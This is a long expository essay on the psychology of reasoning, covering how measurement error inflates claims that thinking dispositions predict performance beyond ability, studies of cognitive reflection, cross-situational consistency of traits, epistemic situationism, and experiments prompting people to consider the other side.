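Every ability test contains some random error, so controlling for test scores leaves some real differences in ability uncontrolled. Any measure that correlates with ability then appears to predict performance beyond ability. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, argue that many claims of incremental validity in the social sciences rest on this mistake. Some of the evidence for dispositions holds up under better methods, but it is weaker than the regression studies suggest.

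### Ice cream and swimming pools

Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, so they correlate even though neither causes the other. The correlation was 0.49 in a sample of 120 days, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02.

They then replaced the thermometer with people's ratings of how hot it felt. These ratings had a reliability of only 0.40, so 60 percent of their variance was random error. Ice cream sales still correlated with deaths at 0.33 after the ratings were controlled for. This false link was statistically significant in 92 percent of 10,000 simulations.

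The link remains because two days with the same rating can still differ in temperature, and ice cream sales partly reflect that difference. Scores on an open-mindedness questionnaire may likewise reflect differences in ability that an ability test misses.

### A disposition with no effect of its own

Suppose performance on a reasoning task depends on ability and not at all on actively open-minded thinking (AOT). Suppose also that true ability correlates at 0.60 with task performance and at 0.50 with AOT scores. AOT scores and task performance then correlate at 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, entirely because of ability.

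In a regression that includes both predictors, AOT's standardized weight is its correlation with the task, minus the product of ability's two correlations, divided by 1 minus the square of the correlation between ability and AOT. With a perfect ability test, the weight is

(0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0,

which is correct. Now suppose the test has a reliability of 0.64. Random error multiplies each of the test's correlations by the square root of its reliability, here 0.8, so they fall to 0.48 and 0.40. The correlation between AOT and the task stays at 0.30, because it doesn't involve the ability test. The weight becomes

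(0.30 − 0.48 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.13,

and AOT appears to explain an extra 1.4 percent of the variance. In the 2011 study by Toplak, West and Stanovich, the questionnaires added 2.1 percentage points to ability. The ability measures in that study were probably more reliable than 0.64, since they combined several tests, but the real contributions are small enough for an error of this kind to matter.

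With 400 people, the false weight of 0.13 would be about 2.7 times its standard error, and researchers would have roughly a 77 percent chance of finding it statistically significant. That chance would be 27 percent with 100 people and almost 100 percent with 1,600. Larger samples make the mistake more likely because they reduce only sampling error. They don't make the ability test any less noisy, so the estimate converges on 0.13 instead of zero.

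The problem is much milder when the correlations are weaker and the tests are better. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 300 people, correlations of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.8, researchers would wrongly credit the extra predictor 9 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. With 30,000 people and a reliability of 0.4, they would do so 76 percent of the time, even with correlations of only 0.2.

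### How much error would be enough

The same formula gives the reliability at which error in the ability test would account for all of a disposition's apparent contribution. In the previous section's example, ability correlated at 0.45 with the task and at 0.30 with AOT, and AOT correlated at 0.35 with the task. AOT's weight falls to zero if the ability test's reliability is 0.45 × 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.39. Few ability tests are that unreliable, so ordinary measurement error would shrink AOT's contribution without eliminating it.

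However, the added prediction depends heavily on how closely AOT and ability are related. *Is IQ related to actively open-minded thinking?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) found a correlation of 0.43 in a sample of 670 people. The table shows how many percentage points of variance AOT would really add in each case, depending on the reliability of the ability test.

| Observed correlation of ability and AOT | Perfect ability test | Reliability 0.80 | Reliability 0.64 |
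|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.43 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Error in the disposition measure has the opposite effect: it makes the disposition's contribution look smaller than it is. If the AOT scale has a reliability of 0.84, correcting for this error raises the 3.7 points in the table to 4.5. Correcting only the ability test therefore biases the comparison somewhat against dispositions.

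### What latent-variable models do

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend testing such claims with latent variables, which researchers estimate from what several imperfect measures have in common. If people take three reasoning tests, each score reflects their ability plus some error specific to that test. The errors are unrelated to one another, so whatever the three tests share should be ability. A structural equation model estimates this shared part and uses it as the predictor instead of the raw scores. In the example above, the model would recover the true correlations of 0.60 and 0.50, and AOT's weight would return to zero.

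A latent variable model works only if the tests' errors are unrelated. If three tests use the same question format, their scores may all partly reflect a knack for that format, which the model would count as ability. The model also can't recover anything the tests leave out. A latent variable built from vocabulary and pattern tests may contain almost no random error and still miss differences in numeracy. When researchers have only one score for ability, they have to assume a reliability, and Westfall and Yarkoni suggest trying a range of values to see whether the conclusion changes.

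Latent-variable models also need larger samples. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a case where the two predictors overlap heavily and the one of interest correlates modestly (0.2) with the outcome among people of equal ability. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation, researchers need about 200 people if they can measure ability perfectly, 400 if the measure's reliability is 0.8, and 2,300 if it is 0.4. Many studies of dispositions have had only a few hundred participants.

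### Rationality and general intelligence

In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) used latent variables to test whether rationality tests measure anything besides intelligence. They gave ten ability tests and four rationality tests to 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and Atlanta. The latent variables for rationality and general intelligence correlated at 0.54, so they shared 29 percent of their variance. A model that fixed the correlation at 1 fitted the data significantly worse. The rationality tests still shared some variance with one another after the model accounted for general intelligence.

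Random error in the tests therefore can't explain the whole gap between rationality and intelligence. But the rationality factor in this study was narrow. It accounted for 74 percent of the variance in problems like the Linda problem, 33 percent in problems that set a stereotype against group sizes, and only 11 percent in a task about testing rules. Burgoyne and colleagues left out the fourth test, which resembled the virus problem, because people who did well on everything else gave answers on it that were further from the correct one. This was sensible, since some of the test's questions were confusing, but it made the remaining tests look more like measures of one thing.

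Performance on a broader set of rational thinking tasks may be more closely related to intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.695 between scores on the 20-subtest Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking and a short ability test, and correcting for measurement error would raise it further.

Part of the link between rationality and intelligence came from attention control, the ability to stay focused on a goal despite distractions. In one test, a symbol flashes on one side of a screen, and people have to look away from it to catch a letter that appears briefly on the other side. Rationality correlated at 0.56 with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning, but the correlation fell to 0.32 after accounting for attention control.

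The result on attention control complicates the case for dispositions. Some people may be better than others at resisting an automatic response, even when everyone is told to resist it, so setting aside a tempting answer may depend on ability as well as inclination. An ordinary intelligence test could miss some of this ability, and its effect might then be wrongly attributed to dispositions. Burgoyne and colleagues expect attention control to account for some of what dispositions now seem to explain.

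Burgoyne and colleagues did not test this, because they gave no disposition questionnaire. More than two-thirds of the variance in their rationality factor remains unexplained, and dispositions are only one candidate, along with knowledge of probability and the similar format of the questions. They also describe a 2016 study by Jackson and others in which three things fully explained the correlations between different reasoning tests: fluid intelligence, how much weight people gave to evidence as it built up, and how much evidence they required before deciding. The last resembles a thinking disposition, although it came from a model of people's decisions rather than a questionnaire.

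*Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, a twin study by Bates in the journal *Intelligence*, suggests the opposite. Readers discussing the study online report that the best of the three models Bates compared treated rationality as wholly part of general ability. According to PsyPost's *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, tests with larger sets of problems could confirm or refine the findings. This limitation is important because a short test contains so much random error that anything distinctive about it is hard to detect.

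### What biased answers have in common

Erceg, Galić and Bubić measured thinking dispositions in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks* (2022). They gave tests of ten biases to 253 students in Zagreb and tests of seven biases to 210 working-age adults. A single factor fitted best in both groups, but it explained only 12 percent of the variance in the students' scores and 22 percent in the adults', so whether someone shows a particular bias depends mostly on things specific to that bias. The factor also did not predict how many bad outcomes people reported from their own decisions.

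Numeracy and AOT explained most of the little that the tasks had in common. Among the students, a latent-variable model with numeracy, AOT and fluid intelligence explained 61 percent of the variance in the common factor. Numeracy accounted for 47 percentage points and AOT for 14, while fluid intelligence added almost nothing. Among the adults, who took no separate intelligence test, numeracy and AOT together explained 75 percent.

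This is probably the best error-corrected evidence that AOT contributes something beyond intelligence. The simpler check on reliability supports the same conclusion. The students' scores on the rationality factor correlated at 0.40 with AOT and at 0.30 with intelligence, and AOT and intelligence correlated at only 0.16. For noise in the intelligence test to explain AOT's contribution, the test's reliability would have to be 0.30 × 0.16 / 0.40, or 0.12, but it was 0.83.

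There are still reasons for caution. The 14 percent is a share of a factor that explains 12 percent of the variance in the tasks, so it amounts to less than 2 percent of the variance overall, although AOT may also help with particular tasks. A sample of 253 is small for a model with so many latent variables. Students are also a favourable group for this test, because their AOT scores had so little to do with their intelligence. Separating the two would be harder in a sample like the one where the correlation was 0.43.

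The model's measure of "numeracy" was also the students' score on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Erceg, Galić and Bubić treated the CRT as a good test of numeracy and little else. If it also measures whether students check their answers, dispositions account for some of the 47 points as well as the 14.

### Cognitive reflection with mathematics controlled

*A reflection on cognitive reflection* (Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić, 2020), an earlier study of students, found that largely the same traits explained performance on the CRT and on a numeracy test without tempting answers. Other researchers had found that each test predicted good judgment with the other controlled for, but Westfall and Yarkoni show that this is weak evidence that the tests measure different things. If two tests with a reliability of 0.8 measure exactly the same trait, and that trait correlates at 0.5 with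 the outcome, both tests will seem to contribute independently in more than 65 percent of samples of 300.

In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) tested whether the CRT measures something other than mathematical ability. The team included Frederick, who created the CRT, and two researchers who had argued that it was just a mathematics test. The team gave 4,407 people an eight-item CRT and eight mathematics problems without tempting answers. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.75, or 0.88 after correcting for measurement error, but a model with two traits still fitted the data better than a model with one.

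Meyer and colleagues then predicted four outcomes from raw CRT scores and an error-free estimate of mathematical ability. This put the CRT at a disadvantage, because only the mathematics test was corrected for measurement error. The CRT's weight was 0.06 for ordinary arithmetic, 0.24 for beliefs, such as accepting evolution and rejecting the paranormal, 0.21 for choices about money and risk, and 0.42 for tricky problems that needed little or no mathematics. When they corrected both tests, mathematical ability no longer helped to predict the beliefs or choices.

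In a further experiment that did not depend on such corrections, Meyer and colleagues told people which CRT problems they had got wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9. Because people no longer had to notice their own mistakes, the new scores should have measured mathematics more and reflection less. As expected, they predicted arithmetic better than the original scores did, and predicted choices and performance on the tricky problems less well. They predicted beliefs about equally well.

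This is strong evidence that the CRT measures more than mathematics, and the sample was large enough to separate two traits that correlate at 0.88, which is difficult with a few hundred students. The evidence that reflection makes people more rational is weaker, because the tricky problems have the same design as the CRT and a preference for waiting or taking a gamble isn't necessarily rational.

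Meyer and colleagues also controlled for mathematics rather than general intelligence. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) reports that a seven-item CRT with a reliability of 0.70 correlated at 0.62 with the 16-item intelligence test that the Zagreb students took. If the intelligence test was as reliable as in Zagreb (0.83), the correlation without measurement error would be 0.62 / √(0.70 × 0.83), or about 0.81. Roughly a third of the real variation in CRT scores would then be independent of intelligence, and some of that would reflect numeracy.

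### A study that could settle the question

The claim that rationality tests measure something besides general intelligence holds up fairly well after correction for measurement error, at least for probability problems, though Bates's result is a reason not to treat it as settled. The claim that dispositions are that additional factor is less secure. AOT still predicted performance after correction for error in one modest sample of students. Reflection did too, but in an analysis that left out general intelligence. Neither study ruled out attention control as an explanation.

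A decisive study would measure everything in the same people, using several tests of each kind:

- **Ability** would include fluid intelligence, numeracy, attention control and knowledge of the relevant rules.
- **Dispositions** would include questionnaires and behaviour, such as how much information people look up before answering.
- **Reasoning problems** would come in several formats, with matched versions with and without a tempting wrong answer.

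The study should include about 2,000 adults with a wide range of ability, since Westfall and Yarkoni estimate that detecting a correlation of 0.1 beyond ability takes 1,600 people even when the reliability is 0.8. If dispositions contribute to rational performance beyond ability, the latent variable for dispositions should still predict success when all the abilities are controlled for, mainly on problems with a tempting wrong answer. If its contribution disappears once the model includes attention control and numeracy, the regression studies probably credited dispositions with the effects of abilities that their tests had missed.

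## How consistent thinking habits are across situations

A thinking disposition can explain good reasoning only if people show it in more than one situation. Psychologists have disputed since the 1920s whether any disposition is that consistent. They argued about honesty and sociability long before anyone asked about thinking, but the main result seems to apply to thinking too. A person's average over many acts is stable, even though one act is a poor predictor of the next.

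The dispute is about cross-situational consistency, the degree to which people keep their rank order on a tendency from one kind of situation to another. People are inconsistent in this sense if those who check a mortgage most carefully before signing are not the ones who check a headline most carefully. Almost everyone checks a mortgage more carefully than a headline, but that difference doesn't count as inconsistency.

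### Honesty tests and the person–situation debate

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when it seemed nobody would find out. In one test, children marked their own papers from an answer key, not knowing the researchers had a record of their original answers. In another, they could pocket coins from a puzzle. Correlations between tests averaged about 0.23, so a child who altered answers was not much more likely than a classmate to take the money.

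Theodore Newcomb found less consistency. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recounts that Newcomb studied how outgoing 51 boys at a summer camp were in 21 situations, using daily records of such things as how much each boy talked at the table. The correlations between situations averaged about 0.14. Newcomb was shocked and eventually turned to social psychology.

Walter Mischel reviewed decades of such findings in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. He argued that correlations between a trait and a behaviour, or between behaviour in two situations, seldom exceed 0.30, or 0.40 at most. Even a correlation of 0.40 leaves 84 percent of the variance unexplained. Many psychologists took the book as an attack on the idea of personality, though Mischel says he meant that they had looked for consistency in the wrong place.

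Some defenders replied that the full evidence would give a higher figure. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, notes that this is hard to prove or disprove because the literature covers more than 80 years and thousands of studies. In three other replies, defenders accepted the low correlations but disputed what follows from them.

### Epstein's reply: averaging over occasions

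In 1979 Seymour Epstein argued that a single act, like a single question on a test, is too unreliable to reveal much about anyone. He argued that researchers should average a person's behaviour over many occasions before asking whether it is consistent.

Suppose that any two occasions correlate at 0.20. Then 20 percent of the variance in a single score reflects lasting differences between people, and 80 percent is peculiar to the occasion. Averaging leaves the lasting part alone but divides the rest by the number of occasions. Over 25 occasions, the 80 shrinks to 3.2, and the lasting part makes up 20 / 23.2, or 86 percent, of what remains. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answer directly. If r is the correlation between single occasions and k is the number of occasions, the reliability of the average is

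A thinking habit can be only weakly consistent from one situation to the next and still be measured reliably by averaging across many situations. If measures of the habit in different situations have an average correlation of r = 0.20, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k = 25 situations as R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 25 × 0.20 / (1 + 24 × 0.20) ≈ 0.86.

This is the formula for standardized Cronbach's alpha, with occasions in place of questionnaire items. The average over another 25 occasions would correlate with the first average at about 0.86.

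Data from everyday life fit this account. In 1984 Diener and Larsen analysed reports that 42 people completed on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions, about 84 each. Single responses were rarely consistent from one situation to another, but people's averages tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations.

Mischel accepts the arithmetic of averaging but objects that it shows only that people differ overall, and discards information about the situations in which they differ. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare such averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only climate averages would never learn to forecast the weather.

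If the 25 occasions are 25 mornings at the same desk, their average reliably measures what someone does at that desk. It shows stability over time, but may be a poor guide to what they do elsewhere.

### Mischel and Shoda's reply: if–then patterns

Mischel and Shoda looked for consistency in the variation itself. Two people may be equally aggressive on average, but one is aggressive towards people he has power over and the other towards people who have power over him. If each keeps to his pattern, the variation reflects something about the person rather than measurement error. Mischel and Shoda describe such patterns as "if … then" relations, in which a person does X if A happens but Y if B happens.

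They tested the idea at a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, many of whom had behaviour problems:

1. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child responded in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.
2. The researchers converted each child's score into a difference from the average child in the same situation. This removed the fact that, for instance, teasing provokes nearly everyone.
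3. They split the observations into two separate sets and correlated each child's pattern in one set with the same child's pattern in the other.

If the remaining variation were noise, these correlations would average zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than others after a warning from an adult but less so when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly.

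The patterns are real but only moderately stable, and those for helpful talk are barely stable. Each child's correlation is also very noisy because it is calculated from only five situations.

If–then patterns may explain why people believe so firmly that they are consistent. Researchers observed how conscientious 63 college students were in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who described themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than the rest. But their if–then patterns were fairly stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, while the patterns of those who called themselves inconsistent were hardly stable at all.

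### Fleeson's reply: wide variation around a stable average

William Fleeson thinks both sides of the person-situation debate are right. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes studies in which people rated their current behaviour several times a day, sometimes for weeks, on five broad traits, including intellect, the one closest to a thinking disposition. The typical person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than people's averages differed from one another. Yet people's averages for one week correlated with their averages for another at about 0.9, among the highest correlations in psychology.

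The second of these facts follows almost automatically from the first, although they sound contradictory. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites estimates that 18 to 33 percent of the variance in such momentary ratings lies between people. That share is also the correlation to expect between two ratings of the same person at random moments. With five ratings a day, or 35 a week, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an expected correlation between two weekly averages of 0.88 for the low estimate and 0.95 for the high one.

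The figure of 0.9 still needs some discounting. People rate their own behaviour, so a fixed self-image could make the weekly averages more stable. The averages are also stable partly because people usually have the same job, family and colleagues from one week to the next.

### Thinking habits over time

Scores on disposition measures are quite stable over time. Sadowski and Gülgöz reported in 1992 that need for cognition scores correlated at 0.88 over seven weeks. In 2018 Stagnaro, Pennycook and Rand found that earlier and later CRT scores correlated at about 0.8 among more than 3,000 people. There is less retest evidence for AOT scales. Baron and Gürçay-Morris found that training raises AOT scores, but a trait can respond to teaching and still be stable in ordinary life.

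The CRT's retest correlation is oddly higher than the internal consistency of its three problems (an alpha of 0.66 in the Australian sample), probably because people see the same problems again. Someone who has learned how to solve the bat-and-ball problem gets it right each time, and someone who never noticed that 10 cents is wrong gives that answer again. Both patterns raise the retest correlation, as does lasting skill at arithmetic. The correlation is therefore a generous upper limit on how stable the tendency to check is.

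A high retest correlation on a questionnaire shows that people describe themselves, or good thinking, in the same way seven weeks later, but not that they think in the same way in different situations, such as on Monday morning and Friday night.

Repeated testing in daily life could show how consistent a person's thinking habits are across situations. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (2023) argues for measuring cognitive performance as Fleeson measured behaviour, with many short tests over several weeks. To test reflection this way, researchers would give people a few new problems with tempting wrong answers each day and record how tired, hurried or interested they were.

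### From one task to another

Consistency across tasks is much lower. Erceg, Galić and Bubić found a single factor that explained 12 percent of the variance in the Zagreb students' bias scores and 22 percent in the adults'. If every task contributed equally, any two tasks would correlate at about 0.12 among the students and 0.22 among the adults. Avoiding biases therefore seems to be about as consistent as sociability at camp, for which Newcomb found a correlation of 0.14, or honesty at school, for which Hartshorne and May found 0.23.

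Epstein's reply applies here too. With an average correlation of 0.12 between tasks, the total score has a reliability of 0.58 on ten tasks and 0.73 on twenty.

Low correlations between bias tasks can occur even when people's thinking habits are consistent. Researchers often measure a bias with one or two problems, so much of each score is luck. If each task has a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.12 corresponds to 0.24 without measurement error. The tasks also call for different knowledge, so a person who checks every answer may still solve the Linda problem and fail the virus problem.

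Thinking habits may also be less consistent than the correlations suggest, because what the tasks have in common reflects ability as well as disposition. In the Zagreb study, numeracy explained more than three times as much of the common factor as actively open-minded thinking (AOT) did. Thinking habits may therefore account for very little of the consistency across tasks.

### From one subject to another

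The second shop manager, who looked up the other branches before blaming the rival, might go home and repeat a claim about crime that suits her party without checking it. This is plausible because research on myside bias finds that people who show strong bias on one issue don't tend to show it on another. However, Baron and Streicher found that people who approve of looking for drawbacks in some examples tend to approve of it in others. Their finding is about what people think good thinking requires, so the manager may sincerely approve of checking claims about crime even when she doesn't do it.

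Someone who checks explanations when the question is about sales but defends her party when it is about politics fits Mischel and Shoda's account well. A colleague might do the opposite, accepting the first explanation at work but reading both sides on politics, and the two could get identical scores on a general scale of actively open-minded thinking (AOT).

Researchers could test this by adapting the camp study. They would give the same people comparable problems about work, money, health and politics, express each score as a difference from the average for that topic, and repeat the exercise with new problems some months later. If each person's pattern recurred, the variation would be a stable characteristic of that person. They would need to control for knowledge, since the manager may check sales figures at work only because she knows where they are.

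Thinking habits should vary somewhat with the situation. Mischel argues that people adapt better when they distinguish finely between situations, which agrees with Baron's advice to search only as far as a question deserves. The manager's inconsistency would count against her because she stops checking when an error matters and her loyalties are involved.

### Epistemic situationism

Philosophers have turned the low correlations into an argument about knowledge. Virtue epistemology is the view that knowledge depends on intellectual virtues. Responsibilists take these to be traits of character such as open-mindedness and curiosity. Reliabilists mean any dependable way of reaching the truth, such as good eyesight or sound inference. Alfano, in *Expanding the situationist challenge to responsibilist virtue epistemology* (2012), argued that three claims cannot all be true:

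1. Most people know quite a lot.
2. Knowledge is true belief that a person acquires and keeps through intellectual virtue.
3. Most people's intellectual dispositions are not virtues, because trivial and irrelevant features of a situation strongly influence them.

The second and third claims together imply that most people know little, which contradicts the first. Few philosophers want to accept that conclusion, so a defender of virtue epistemology has to reject the third claim, which Mark Alfano calls epistemic situationism.

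His case for it is that people's actual traits are narrow, such as open-mindedness while in a good mood, or the courage to disagree with a group as long as somebody else does too. The second example comes from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which many people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. For the moral version of the argument, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so. The paper looks for the same weakness in language models.

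Alfano argues against reliabilists that people reach most of their inferred beliefs by heuristics, or mental shortcuts, which are not reliable enough to be virtues. One shortcut is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This leads people to guess that a text contains more seven-letter words ending in "ing" than seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place.

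Lauren Olin and John Doris reach a similar conclusion in *Vicious Minds* (2014). They reason that a virtue must be reliable, but trivial changes in context produce large changes in how well people think, so we have reason to doubt that people have such virtues. Hardly anyone meets a high standard of reliability. A philosopher can lower the standard until ordinary people meet it, but Olin and Doris argue that the theory then loses much of its appeal as an ideal.

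### Replies from virtue epistemologists

Linda Zagzebski's version of virtue epistemology requires only an act of intellectual virtue, which means doing what a virtuous person would do, and for the same sort of reason, even without having the trait. Alfano responds in *Epistemic Situationism* (2017) that this leaves the acts unexplained. If people are open-minded only in good moods, it is unclear why they would regularly do open-minded things in bad ones.

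Some other defenders cite the psychologists' if–then patterns as evidence that virtues are possible. Alfano answers that Mischel and Shoda offer a framework for building theories of personality, but that nobody has yet used it to build and test a theory of virtue. He also argues, correctly, that correlations of 0.19 to 0.47 are far too low to predict particular acts.

Jayawickreme and colleagues defended the idea of moral virtue using Epstein's method of averaging behavior across many occasions. But averages suit some virtues better than others. Being fair on most days is enough to make someone a fair person, but a person who commits a terrible crime even one day a year lacks self-control. Carter and Gordon argue that open-mindedness does not require near-perfect consistency. That seems right, since a person who considers the other side nine times in ten is more open-minded than almost everyone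 else.

John Turri and Duncan Pritchard instead require less for knowledge. For Turri, a true belief is knowledge if it comes from an ability that does better than chance. Pritchard lets the person's own ability contribute only a little when the surroundings are helpful, as when a stranger gives a tourist the right directions. Alfano considers this a concession and suspects that it counts too many beliefs as knowledge. He imagines a student who can rule out only one of four answers. She asks the teacher to remove two others and settles on the one that is left, which is correct. She has used some ability and has a true belief, but most people would hesitate to say that she knows the answer.

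*Thinking Twice about Virtue and Vice* (Axtell, 2017) probably gives the best reply to Alfano's argument about heuristics. Alfano's claim that people form beliefs through heuristics "rather than" virtues assumes that a heuristic can't be a virtue. Axtell argues that quick and slow thinking are each highly reliable when they suit the problem. A fielder who runs so that the ball keeps rising steadily in view will usually catch it, and would do worse trying to calculate its path. Axtell also argues that the studies Alfano cites are too few and too selective to show that people generally fail to use the right shortcut in the right place.

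The existence of intellectual vices may be easier to defend than that of virtues, because a person can have a vice without showing it every time. Someone who falls for one fraud in three is gullible, for example. Cassam, in *Vice Epistemology*, argues that situationist findings pose no serious threat to the existence of traits such as gullibility and dogmatism, which sometimes help to explain why a person believes conspiracy theories.

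### Experiments that did not replicate

Since Alfano first made his argument, several famous demonstrations of trivial influences have failed to replicate. In the first Many Labs project, published in 2014, researchers retested 13 findings with more than 6,000 people. Seeing an American flag did not make people more conservative, and a faint picture of money did not make them more supportive of the existing social order. Researchers have also failed to replicate the finding that hard-to-read type makes people reason more carefully.

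The classic experiment behind the moral version was always weak evidence. In 1972, Isen and Levin reported that 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a telephone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. Two attempts to repeat the experiment in the 1970s found no effect.

Other findings have replicated. Many Labs confirmed framing effects and anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. When Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's experiment in Switzerland in 2023, people still went along with the group's wrong answer about a third of the time. But when six people all disagree with someone about a line, their disagreement is some evidence about the line, so this influence is neither trivial nor wholly irrelevant.

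In response to the replication problem, Alfano now recommends suspending judgment on his argument against responsibilists, which relied heavily on mood and similar influences. He maintains his argument against reliabilists, which relies on heuristics. This division matches the evidence fairly well, since the finding that most people make certain errors has held up best. However, that finding provides little evidence about whether individuals keep their rank order across situations.

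### How much consistency the claim needs

Dispositions can contribute to rational performance even if people are far less consistent than virtue epistemology requires. The table assumes, as before, that a person's behaviour on one occasion correlates at 0.20 with their behaviour on another. The last column gives the correlation between a person's average and their behaviour on one new occasion, which is √(R × 0.20).

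| Occasions averaged | Reliability of the average (R) | Correlation with one new occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The middle column approaches 1, but the last can never exceed √0.20, or about 0.45. This is why Epstein and Mischel could both be right. If scores follow a bell curve, about 83 percent of people who are above average over 25 occasions will be above average over the next 25. Only about 64 percent of them will be above average on the next single occasion, compared with 50 percent by chance.

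A modest average tendency is therefore enough to predict how someone does on a battery of tasks or over a year of decisions at work, but not whether they will check a particular answer. Reliabilists often have in mind processes that are right more than 90 percent of the time, and no disposition measure comes close to justifying that much confidence in a single judgment. A patient deciding whether to trust a diagnosis would learn more by asking which alternatives the doctor considered than by seeing the doctor's AOT score.

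Even an average score predicts a person's average performance only in situations like the ones tested. In most test batteries, a stranger gives people neutral puzzles in a quiet room. A high score predicts success on similar puzzles, and perhaps in evaluating an insurance policy or a sales report, but it is poor evidence of how the person will evaluate an argument against their own politics.

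## Prompting people to think more carefully

Some prompts make people think more carefully, at least for the next few minutes. The most effective prompts give a specific instruction, such as to argue for the other side, or show people a common mistake. Extra time alone does not seem to help, and subtle cues such as hard-to-read type have failed in large replications. Few studies show that the improvement lasts or carries over to other kinds of problems.

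### What a prompt can reveal

If a prompt can get almost anyone to check an answer, then checking depends partly on the situation. Dispositions can still matter when there is no prompt.

Prompts can help show why people perform differently. Suppose careful thinkers solve 70 percent of a set of problems and careless thinkers solve 40 percent, and researchers then tell everyone to check each answer. If both groups now solve about 70 percent, the careless thinkers had the ability but weren't inclined to use it. If the careless thinkers stay near 40 percent, they probably lack ability or knowledge.

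The results of experiments that prompt people to think more carefully are hard to interpret. Telling people to check their answers also tells them that something may be wrong, so it makes up for a failure to notice when checking is needed (poor sensitivity) as well as a weak inclination to check. An instruction that explains the mistake also supplies knowledge. An instruction may fail because careless people ignored it. Most experiments also report only the average improvement, which doesn't show whether the gap between careful and careless thinkers closed.

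### Asking for the other side

*Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) describes the experiment in which arguments for the other side rose by 700 percent. Twenty high-school pupils each thought about a public issue and wrote down their thoughts, which included an average of 0.7 arguments against their own view. An investigator then asked them a series of general questions that gave no hints about the issue, and they produced an average of 4.9 more opposing arguments.

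When Perkins told 20 other pupils to give as many reasons as they could on both sides, the average number of arguments they gave for the other side more than doubled, from 0.8 to 2.0. This was still only about a quarter of the gain from step-by-step questions.

Before they began, the pupils in the first experiment had also listed advice for thinking well. Those who listed more advice gave a smaller share of arguments for the other side (a correlation of −0.44), so knowing what good thinking involves did not make them do it. The questions changed the pupils' arguments more than their conclusions, and only 3 of the 20 switched sides.

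Instructions can have a similar effect on written work. People whom Wolfe and Britt told to do balanced research for an essay used more information from the other side than people who weren't told to. In an experiment on how people judge scientific evidence, reminding participants of their scientific reasoning skills reduced myside bias only when the researchers also told them to apply those skills to the task.

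Telling people to set their opinions aside may also change who does well. In logic problems such as the one about roses, researchers usually tell people to ignore what they believe, and more intelligent people show less belief bias. Most studies of myside bias don't include this instruction, and in those studies intelligence is hardly related to how biased people are. In 2008, Stanovich and West told one group of Americans that a German car was unusually dangerous to people in other vehicles, and 78 percent wanted the United States to ban it. Another group read the same statistics about an American car, and only 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent participants were as biased as the others.

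Stanovich and West's explanation is that ability helps people set an opinion aside once they know they should. If so, a clear instruction could reduce bias on average while widening the gap between more and less able people. Perkins's data slightly support this. Scores on a short intelligence test correlated at −0.18 with arguments for the other side before the questions and at 0.40 during them, although neither correlation is statistically significant with 20 pupils.

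### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair does little if they already think they are being fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared this instruction with a more specific one. In their first experiment, people evaluated studies of the death penalty. Some were told to be as unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. In the second experiment, people tested their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair.

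Considering the opposite also reduces anchoring on arbitrary numbers. In a study published in 2000, experts were less influenced by an anchor when they had to explain why it might be wrong. A general warning seems less useful. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) ran three replications with 657 people and found no evidence that forewarning them about anchoring reduced it. Need for cognition made no difference either.

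Later results for considering the opposite are mixed. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* describes an experiment in which people rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered two of four ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations and reduced their stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 74 to 68 percent. These differences are significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which is more lenient.

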